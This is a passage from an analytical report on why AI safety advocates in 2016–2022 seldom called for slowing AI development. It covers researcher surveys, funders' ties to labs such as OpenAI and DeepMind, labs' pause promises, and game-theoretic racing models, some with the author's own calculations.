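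One remedy would be to create an independent field of AI risk studies. He had thought it would be even better to convince people in the industry, because safety advocates would then have the industry's own experts on their side, which would put them in a stronger position than climate campaigners. So he thought they should not antagonise the industry, and should not call for bans, "at least not yet".

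The comparison exaggerates a little. Stuart Russell, an acknowledged expert, worked at a university, as did many of the field's other leading researchers. But most of them studied how to make AI work better, which is closer to petroleum engineering than to climatology. In 2022 no large profession studied what advanced AI would do to the world. The argument is also awkward for its supporters, because it makes the verdict on a technology depend on the people who would lose the most from an unfavourable one.

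The commenter had since changed his mind, and gave two reasons. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI had dropped from around 2040 to around 2030, which left less time for patient persuasion. He had also assumed that a ban or slowdown would become easier as AGI approached, because compelling demonstrations and near misses would wake people up, and he no longer relied on that assumption. (Others in the thread were arguing about whether the subject was taboo at all.)

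He had been saving the community's goodwill for a later and better moment to call for restrictions, and had come to doubt that the moment would arrive in time. Neither reason he gave was about AI researchers, and he did not report that they had turned out to be more tolerant than he feared. Anyone who said "not yet" needed some idea of when the time would come, but many who shared his caution never gave a date.

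Another forum commenter, who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory, objected to the plan for a different reason. In his experience, most practitioners make moral decisions in response to social approval and disapproval, and good arguments have little effect on them. If so, Byrnes's patient teaching would convert few people. Safety people might achieve more by glaring a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, as Alexander had considered doing, instead of congratulating him. The two approaches rest on different guesses about what sways practitioners, and in 2022 nobody had tested either at scale.

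### What machine learning researchers told surveyors

An early poll of AI researchers seemed to confirm the community's fears. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence, and of the 80 who replied, 92.5 per cent chose either "more than 25 years" or "never". But he had not asked whether it would be dangerous, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply that autumn. Respondents who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away could still have been worried about it.

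Three larger surveys did include questions about danger or safety. All drew on authors from the two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (spelled NIPS until 2018) and ICML.

| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Want a higher priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at the 2015 conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the 2018 conferences, plus some from the 2016 survey | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 68% |
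| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the 2021 conferences | 738 of about 4,270 (17%) | 69% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the 2016 survey. Its lead author, Katja Grace, later criticised the silence about slowing down. The team asked respondents to divide their probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave 25 per cent to a good outcome and 20 per cent to an extremely good one, against 10 per cent for a bad outcome and 5 per cent for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

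In May and June 2016, a few months after the Luddite Award, only 12 per cent of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give less priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, while four times as many wanted it to give more. The mockery had come from a vocal part of the field and its admirers, and the typical researcher was much less hostile than Ng's joke implied. Several people in the safety community had helped to collect these figures, so the community had them by May 2017.

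*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2019 results, focusing on how researchers thought people should manage AI. Support for safety research had risen to 68 per cent, but the survey defined AI safety so broadly that respondents could support it with either self-driving cars or extinction in mind. The five problems researchers rated most important to manage over the next ten years included bias in criminal justice, safe autonomous vehicles and mass surveillance. They rated value alignment, meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, significantly lower than the American public did.

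In 2022 AI Impacts repeated the question about long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was again 5 per cent. Answers varied widely, with 48 per cent of respondents giving such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and 25 per cent giving it no chance. AI Impacts also asked smaller groups more direct questions. In one group of 149, the median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent. Another group of 162 gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI.

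These two figures are the source of the "5 to 10 per cent" in Grace's essay. The second probability is higher than the first, but it shouldn't be, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording may have prompted them to think about different things. Neither number should be treated as a careful forecast, but they do show that a typical respondent would not have found the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd.

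About four in five of the people contacted for each survey did not respond, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The 2016 team tried to limit this bias by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply.

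The larger problem is that none of these questions was about whether AI should advance more slowly. Someone can want more safety research and still strongly oppose any delay. A researcher who, in line with the 2016 medians, gives 45 per cent to good or extremely good outcomes and 15 per cent to bad ones may regard a slowdown as postponing something worth having. The surveys therefore show that safety advocates could talk about danger without alienating machine learning researchers, but not that they could have called for a slowdown as safely.

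Zhang and colleagues came closest to that question when they asked about limits on research. Most respondents favoured openness, and 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. But only 22 per cent said that researchers must always share the trained model, and 59 per cent supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. Grace lists publishing less as a mild form of slowing down, so a majority accepted something close to slowing down in their own work.

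The surveyed researchers were stricter about weapons. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. A year earlier, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision project. Many people in the field therefore already believed that some AI should not exist and that it was proper to press colleagues about it. Weapons are easier to oppose than general-purpose models, because they are made to kill and few machine learning researchers have built their careers on them. Even so, this opposition is evidence against the idea that AI researchers would see any call for restraint as an attack on their way of life.

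### Grace on defection and punishment

Alexander framed the choice in terms of game theory, under the heading "Cooperate / Defect?". To defect is to take advantage of a partner who is keeping to a bargain. The safety community had a sort of alliance with the capabilities companies, and he thought the argument for betraying it was "pretty slim".

Grace rejected the idea that urging caution was defection against AI researchers. She argued that they presumably did not want to destroy the world, and many of them agreed that AI might do so, so anyone who urged them to be careful was helping them get what they wanted. She also denied that they had a moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it odd that safety people were supposed to cooperate by hiding what they wanted, while capabilities people cooperated by building dangerous AI. She wrote that this arrangement might reflect who had more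 power, but that it should not be called cooperation. If anything was defection, she argued, it was building machines that might plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others built them.

She acknowledged that people in charge of AI development might react badly to a push for slower progress, but argued that this concern should be described as "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". Surveys and experience can test a prediction of punishment, and advocates can weigh that risk against the benefits of speaking. Calling advocacy defection makes it a moral accusation, and a decent person who accepts the accusation will drop the idea without weighing the risks and benefits.

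Grace also worried that if safety people kept describing requests for caution as a betrayal of AI researchers, the researchers might learn to see them that way. She compared this to someone who always calls seeing friends "cheating on my partner". The partner may come to feel hurt by something innocent.

This answers the moral objection fairly well, but Byrnes's objection was mostly practical. He predicted that researchers would stop listening, and they might do that even if they were wrong to feel betrayed. Grace answered this point more tentatively, guessing that the sceptics who would not change their minds were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter, and that people with less at stake in those arguments were easier to convince. The surveys give her some support, since they showed that the profession as a whole was more worried than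 its most vocal members.

Her other answer was that people outside the community could ask for a slowdown. Even if AI researchers would feel betrayed by their friends in AI safety, they could hardly feel betrayed by strangers, many of whom also have a stake in whether AI kills them. She thought it a huge oversight to give up on slowing AI because one group was badly placed to demand it. But outsiders would probably have learned the case for extinction risk from the community's books and essays, so angry researchers might still blame the community for the campaign.

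## How did working with the AI labs discourage calls to slow them?

The AI safety community had many friends at the companies that a slowdown would have affected most. Some members of the community had helped found these companies, and others worked for them or had invested in them. A public call to slow down would have strained those ties, which many people thought gave them a better chance of making AI safe than protest would.

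### Why people who feared AI started AI companies

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI safety proponents had started the best capabilities companies for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before the company existed. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under leaders who cared about safety, so that they could take their time checking their work without having to beat a rival.

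That plan depended on having no serious rival, and in December 2015 OpenAI became one. Its founders had probably started a race with DeepMind, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand their thinking. Sam Altman had once remarked that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman had defended building AI by pointing to other dangers, such as asteroids. Alexander thought this a poor argument because a deadly asteroid is so unlikely, but a better one if the asteroid stands for engineered plagues or nuclear war. This version resembles Beckstead's argument that AI might protect people from all other dangers. Altman also worried that the owners of AI would replace workers and keep all the gains, and a non-profit laboratory offered some protection against that.

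Anthropic's founders presented it as a more cautious alternative to OpenAI. It later raised $580 million, and Alexander wrote that most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who found its safety pitch convincing. He said well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become the kind of company it was supposed to guard against, and he thought it probably would eventually if it hadn't yet.

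Legg's thesis is fairly good evidence of these motives, since he wrote it before he had a company to promote. The public statements are weaker evidence, because a reputation for caution helps a laboratory recruit people and raise money. Whatever the founders privately wanted, the community was clearly involved in the companies. Alexander wrote that the alignment people, besides failing to fight AI companies, "keep creating them and leading investment in them". Anyone in the community who said that nobody should be building such systems would have been criticising their friends' decisions, and perhaps their own.

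### What Open Philanthropy bought for $30 million

The best-documented of these ties is the grant of $10 million a year for three years that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended to OpenAI in March 2017. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, most of which then aimed to advance the state of the art. Open Philanthropy explained that the partnership was a more important reason for the grant than the money. It wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and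 DeepMind clearly fit that description. It argued that such companies would be needed to make safety research respectable, to give safety researchers somewhere to work, and to shape policy if transformative AI seemed near.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to press for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He did not list a slower pace among his aims, which fits Open Philanthropy's expectation that continued AI progress would be good for society on the whole.

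Open Philanthropy knew that the size of its grant to OpenAI would surprise people. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. This was a good forecast, as became clear when ChatGPT was released five years later. But a seat on OpenAI's board was valuable because OpenAI was near the front of AI development. If OpenAI alone had slowed down, the seat would have lost much of its value, so the partnership fitted badly with calls for a slowdown.

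Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yet it was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company must be getting something else, which he thought was endorsement. He described the exchange as "mutual validation", in which a respected funder of safety work aligned itself socially with a company building advanced AI.

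The published terms are consistent with Hoffman's reading but don't prove it. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had plenty of other money. It also said that OpenAI had at first put too much weight on distributing AI widely, when keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be important. So the partnership did not rule out public criticism, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

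Karnofsky's share of the votes on OpenAI's board halved as the board grew. He was one of four directors after Elon Musk left in February 2018, and one of eight when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a year later.

### Taking a job at a lab

Most people in the community could not join a lab's board, but some could get a job at a lab. Alexander thought that the labs' safety teams did good work and that the companies funded them well, and he insisted that the teams were not just for show.

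It was harder to say whether someone worried about AI should take a job that made AI more powerful. A contributor to the EA Forum thread *Agrippa's Shortform* listed reasons it might be a good idea. If effective altruists avoided the top laboratories, people less concerned about safety would fill the posts. Safety-minded researchers and engineers had already set up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Delaying AI might also hurt people it could cure or lift out of poverty. The replacement argument is convincing for an ordinary post with many good applicants, but it is weaker for an unusually gifted researcher, because the laboratory would not find an equal and would move a little more slowly without them.

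In 2022, 80,000 Hours put the question to 11 experts and published their anonymous answers in *Anonymous advice*. The experts disagreed. One began, "Right now I wish AI labs would slow down on the margin", but then qualified the statement. Another pointed out that some safety research is so closely tied to capabilities that it is hard to do one without the other. A third saw many considerations of similar weight on both sides. Another wrote that there was currently no plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world.

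By 2022, the movement's main careers site had published a wish for AI labs to slow down, from an anonymous expert answering a question about jobs. We can infer little from the anonymity, because all 11 experts were anonymous, including those who saw little wrong with lab work. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* was still ambivalent. It recommended such jobs as one of the best ways to gain experience in AI and perhaps to shape a lab's governance, but warned that some of them could do substantial harm.

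Career advice of this kind leaves each reader to decide, as a matter of conscience, whether to contribute to the pace of AI, and doesn't require anyone to tell the company to stop. People who took the job might not have wanted to embarrass their employer, and people who hoped to be hired had a reason to be tactful. This may well have kept some of them quiet, but nobody has measured how many.

### Promises to slow down near the end

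People in AI safety also had some reason to think the labs would restrain themselves when it mattered. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

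This was a remarkable thing for an AI company to promise, but it was narrower than a promise to slow down:

- It applied only when somebody else was ahead. If OpenAI was in the lead, the clause did not require it to do anything.
- The other project had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI would presumably be the judge of that. A careless rival would not qualify, though a careless rival is the one that safety people feared most.
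- OpenAI would help the leading project, which might then finish sooner. Safety could still improve, because a project with no close competitor can afford to spend longer on testing.
- OpenAI left the details to agreements that it would work out case by case, and it named no outside body that could enforce them.

In the Charter, OpenAI also gave a reason for going fast in the meantime. It wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. This addressed, at least on paper, the worry that investors' interests would override the commitment.

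Hassabis's promise was looser. When an interviewer on a DeepMind podcast asked him in March 2022 whether the company had a responsibility to pause at some point, he answered, "Potentially." He said he had always imagined pausing in a "gray zone" before AGI, whose signs might include an AI producing a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that held up. He had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that studying such systems was more pressing than the problems Tao was working on.

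He expected AGI within a decade or two, so he was talking about the fairly near future. He did not say whether DeepMind would pause alone or only if others did too. It was also unclear whether the decision would be his. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and Alexander observed that it had been taking away the lab's autonomy.

In an online discussion in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky urged DeepMind to let researchers keep their results secret without losing pay or promotion. He argued that if a laboratory starts keeping secrets only once AGI is obviously close, it will already have published nearly everything a competitor needs, and the competitor will be only a few months behind. The same reasoning applies to a late pause, since a pause by one laboratory gains less time the closer everyone is to AGI.

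Yudkowsky still thought that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. Someone who believed this could reasonably prefer to stay on good terms with them and ask them to slow down later.

### What the community stood to lose

Safety researchers benefited from good relations with the companies. Alexander mentioned money and access to the newest models, both of which they might lose if they declared war on AI capabilities. Access mattered because only a few companies could train the largest models, and some problems may not show up in smaller ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, said the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI had an interest in believing this, because it makes building more capable models look like part of safety research. But many independent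 safety researchers also wanted to study the newest models.

Alexander also knew of a safety team that was trying to get all the labs to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. He thought friendly companies might also help to draft regulation. He imagined a rule that would let only three big technology companies research AGI and make them do it slowly and carefully. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he was prepared to accept it. Such a rule would have slowed AI development, so his defence of the alliance was partly an argument about how to get a slowdown. He also thought that shaming would hurt only the companies that cared about safety, which leaves open who would then take the lead.

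Yudkowsky gave the most direct account of how the alliance discouraged public warnings about the labs. In the summer of 2022 Kerry Vaughan, who had been criticising AGI companies on Twitter, argued that people who knew the risks and built the technology anyway were recklessly endangering the world. Yudkowsky replied on 4 August, in a tweet that Grace reproduces as an example of the worry that spreading fear would alienate the top labs. He wrote that Vaughan had correctly described the opposing position, which was the main reason he "didn't, and told others not to" connect human extinction with AI labs earlier. He added that he expected the public to be "toothless" against the people who ran the labs.

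Yudkowsky had been writing openly about extinction for years, but he held back from connecting it to particular companies. The tweet shows that he did this deliberately and pressed others to do the same. It doesn't show how many listened. When Vaughan's criticism set off a debate, one reply was that many people at the laboratories were not really aware of the risks because nobody had laid out the case clearly enough. If so, leaving the companies out of the argument may have helped keep their staff comfortable, a drawback Yudkowsky did not mention.

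Yudkowsky explained his reasons more clearly in the September 2021 discussion. A participant asked whether it was hopeless to try to make every AI project harder by stirring up public fear. Yudkowsky asked what this would achieve, suggesting that it might gain three months of delay, or perhaps two years, and lose a tremendous amount of goodwill. He feared that frightened people would turn to a government project, which he thought would be much harder to improve than DeepMind. Another participant answered that public dislike of human genetic engineering had probably slowed it by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not deny this, but replied that the public had rejected the good uses along with the bad and driven the science into other countries.

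Goodwill mattered a lot in this calculation because Yudkowsky saw so little value in a delay. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment in the extra time. Grace thought even a couple of years could be valuable, since safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly. Someone who agrees with her about the value of a delay should be willing to give up much more goodwill to get one.

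### Does it help to be in the room?

Grace discussed the case for influence in a section titled "Safety from speed, clout from complicity". She found it plausible that someone who cares about safety would have good options if they were among the people building AI. But she argued that if the usual argument for AI risk is right, the feelings of the people in charge of a superhuman system matter very little, "so long as they still turn the machines on". She suspected that people generally overrate the benefit of having someone with their own values do a job. Even so, she wrote that she would pay a lot to be there and try.

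Her objection does not cover everything an insider might do. A safety researcher could find a way to make the system safe before anyone turns it on, which is why most of them took the job. If that fails, the researcher can still try to persuade colleagues to leave it off. But someone who has kept their access by never asking colleagues to stop may find it hard to ask then. Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. If she was right, the people with the best access to those leaders were in the best position to ask for one.

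Open Philanthropy took technical advice about AI from people who had a lot to lose from a slowdown. To its credit, when it was about to fund OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and his sister later helped to start Anthropic, and in 2021 Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest.

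Some donors also had a financial interest in the labs. Tallinn and Moskovitz held stakes in Anthropic that would probably be worth more if its models did well. The OpenAI grant, by contrast, bought no shares, since OpenAI was then a non-profit. The conflict of interest that Yampolskiy saw in AI researchers also applied to safety researchers employed by the labs. It could have made them reluctant to recommend a slowdown, even if they already admitted the danger.

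Friendship with people at the labs may have discouraged calls for a slowdown more than money did. Grace noticed that advocating slower AI feels like getting in the way of someone else's project, which seems to need more justification than getting on with one's own. This is even harder when the project is a housemate's.

The argument for the alliance may still have been sincere. AI Impacts described safety researchers who shared the capabilities researchers' hopes for AGI. Those hopes could have led them both to take jobs at AI companies and to decline to campaign against those companies, so the jobs need not have caused their silence.

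### What influence can anyone document?

By the end of 2022, safety people could point to some results besides the safety teams and the Charter. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse, then released it nine months later. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, had developed a way to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT. This made the model more helpful and less offensive, and also a much better product, so the safety research probably helped speed up the industry.

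No laboratory had publicly slowed its main line of research because its safety staff or funders asked it to. OpenAI had not invoked the Charter's clause, and DeepMind had not announced the pause that Hassabis imagined. This is weak evidence against the promises, since both were meant for a stage that the companies did not think they had reached.

Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. When forum users later asked the same question, someone who had discussed it with Karnofsky said he had made space for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to think about them. Another user had heard that the seat led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept private. Private board work can be useful, but outsiders cannot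 check these claims or weigh them against the partnership's downsides.

The forum users also disagreed about whether the grant had made AI arrive sooner. Critics thought the $30 million had let OpenAI run more experiments before it needed investors, and so brought it closer to the results that attracted them. A defender replied that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money earlier. Settling this would require knowing how much investors would have put into OpenAI in 2018 if it had had fewer results to show.

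Criticisms that people held back to protect these ties are just as hard to count. Yudkowsky's tweet is direct testimony, but from only one person. Some evidence suggests that the ties did not prevent private discussion. The people Grace thanked for discussing or encouraging her essay included Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind.

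## Would restraint by careful developers have handed the lead to careless ones?

Even people who would have welcomed slower AI worried that only careful developers would slow down. If a safety-minded laboratory held back and its rivals did not, the world would get much the same AI a little later, from people who took fewer precautions. People argued that such restraint amounted to unilateral disarmament, both for countries, usually with China as the rival, and for companies.

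### OpenAI in 2040 or Facebook in 2044?

Scott Alexander expected a shaming campaign to hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic most. If their leaders changed their minds, or their employees grumbled and quit, he thought the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment measures existed by then, even if they required extra time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had said that AI would be fine and that warnings about existential risk were irresponsible.

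Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates. He wrote that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty extra years might improve alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention. So the answer depends on how much safer a careful company is than a careless one, and on how much each extra year of research helps whoever builds the system. Suppose OpenAI's caution reduced the risk by 10 percentage points. A four-year delay would make up for losing that caution if each year of research made Facebook's system 2.5 points safer. Nobody had good estimates of either effect.

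Grace doubted that caution would help that much, because even safety-minded designers might have no way to make the system safe enough for anyone to survive. If so, everyone would die whether OpenAI built it in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044, and the later date would give people four more years to live.

Regulation could also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Commenting on Grace's essay, Rohin Shah of DeepMind imagined a public campaign that led to limits on computing power for "AGI companies". The limits might bind the companies with AGI safety teams but miss those that scoffed at the idea of AGI and said they were just building powerful tools. This is a good argument against a badly drafted rule, but a rule covering every training run above a certain size, whatever the company called its product, would largely avoid the problem.

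### How far behind were the others?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought restraint would gain less time than Alexander's four years. In a 2022 passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world instead, perhaps a year later.

In *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Over time, increasingly weak developers could do it with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would postpone this deadline, but removing it would require a complete halt to hardware and software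 progress worldwide.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky saw little use in building only weak, safe systems. He expected somebody else to build a strong one six months later. He concluded that whoever reached AGI first would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI. His example, which he said he did not advocate, was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He therefore saw a careful developer's lead as a short period in which that developer had to do something drastic.

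His timescale looks reasonable given what happened after GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, traced how quickly other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Companies and their partners produced nine other comparable models in about a year from May 2021. Meta, Facebook's parent company, completed the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

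The cost of training a comparable model also fell quickly. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that Meta's copy cost $1.7 million, partly because Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. Yudkowsky described this process, in which weaker developers gradually become able to do what only the leader could do before.

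But OpenAI had not held back. It published its methods, and publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the models that followed more than anything else did. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power. They mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful, which a leader that stopped and kept quiet would not have given them. Secrecy would have helped, but probably not for long. Rethink Priorities estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have made the same discoveries in about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

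Rethink Priorities' findings on the number of rivals are more encouraging. Its researcher was 85 per cent confident that no university, tiny company, independent group or state laboratory had built a comparable model on its own in those two years. The builders were companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state body. EleutherAI, the open collective, had tried to copy GPT-3 and failed. One laboratory's restraint would therefore have gained perhaps a year, but a regulator who wanted every developer to hold back would have had only a few companies to deal with.

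Grace also suspected that people treated a temporary delay as no delay at all. She noted that Yudkowsky's scenarios assume a world full of organisations that are either trying to destroy it or badly mistaken about the danger.

### Why would careful teams cut corners?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

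Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. A team therefore keeps cutting until se/μ equals 1/n, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

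They solved two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. Putting some sample values into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
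| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, as does a higher μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Surprisingly, information increases the danger, because teams cut corners when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

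All the teams in this model are equally afraid of disaster, yet they still cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine what would happen if one team refused to, but their model can be used to work this out. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations for the two teams in the table's top row, in the case where neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

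Both teams start with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team switches to complete safety and the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8, but the chance of disaster also falls, to 44 per cent. If the rival hears about the switch before choosing its own safety level, it can take more care and still probably win. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent.

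This works only if the rival is afraid of disaster. If the rival takes no precautions regardless of what others do, the chance of disaster is already 94 per cent when the careful team's safety level is 0.5. It rises to 100 per cent if the careful team moves to complete safety, because that team can no longer win. Alexander's Facebook is closer to this second kind of rival, so his objection holds in the model unless someone can persuade Facebook that the danger is real.

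### Three games

Grace argued that people were too quick to call AI development an arms race. She compared three simple games in which two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build. Building reduces a developer's result by 1 unit. In the arms race, a developer that builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units. Each cell below shows A's result first and B's second.

| Arms race | B builds | B refrains |
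|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| A refrains | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

A does better by building, whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets 9 by building instead of 0, and if B builds, A gets −1 instead of −10. The same is true for B, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who compared AI to an arms race usually had something like it in mind.

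Now suppose that anything either developer builds will certainly destroy the world, which costs each of them 10 units.

| Certain doom | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| A refrains | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Here A should never build. If B refrains, building lowers A's payoff from 0 to −11. If B builds, A dies anyway, and building too would only lower A's payoff by another unit. Grace called this the suicide race. Anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race, however many others are building it.

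Few people were that pessimistic, so her last game has a 50 per cent chance of doom if anybody builds AI. If the world survives, the results are the same as in the arms race, so each result is halfway between those in the other two games.

| 50 per cent doom | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A refrains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does best by copying B. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by refraining. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building. The game can settle with both building or neither building, and both developers are better off if neither builds. Grace thought a developer in this position should talk to its rival. She granted that holding back alone might be pointless if the rival was mistaken about the danger and racing anyway.

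### How likely must doom be before racing stops paying?

Grace pointed out that a low enough chance of doom turns the game back into an arms race and a high enough chance turns it into a suicide race, but she did not calculate the thresholds. The calculation below is this report's own.

Let p be the probability of doom if anybody builds. A's expected results are then:

| | B builds | B refrains |
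|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| A refrains | −10 | 0 |

If B refrains, A does better by building only when 9 − 20p is greater than 0, so p must be below 0.45. If B builds, A does better by building only when −1 − 10p is greater than −10, so p must be below 0.9. A should therefore build whether or not B does if p is below 0.45, and never build if p is above 0.9. Between the two values, each developer does best to copy the other.

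Grace said she had made up her numbers, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival, which few people would accept. If extinction has a payoff of −D instead of −10, building against a rival who refrains gives 9 − (10 + D)p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 9/(10 + D). Raising D from 10 to 100 lowers that threshold from 0.45 to about 0.08. Someone who used Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for p should refuse to build first if extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing to the rival.

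If B builds, A's threshold stays at 0.9 however bad doom is, because A faces the same chance of doom whether or not it joins in, so D cancels out of the comparison. This is the simplest form of the unilateral disarmament argument. A developer who is sure that its rival will build should build too, unless doom is at least 90 per cent likely, even if it would gladly have given up the project had the rival done the same.

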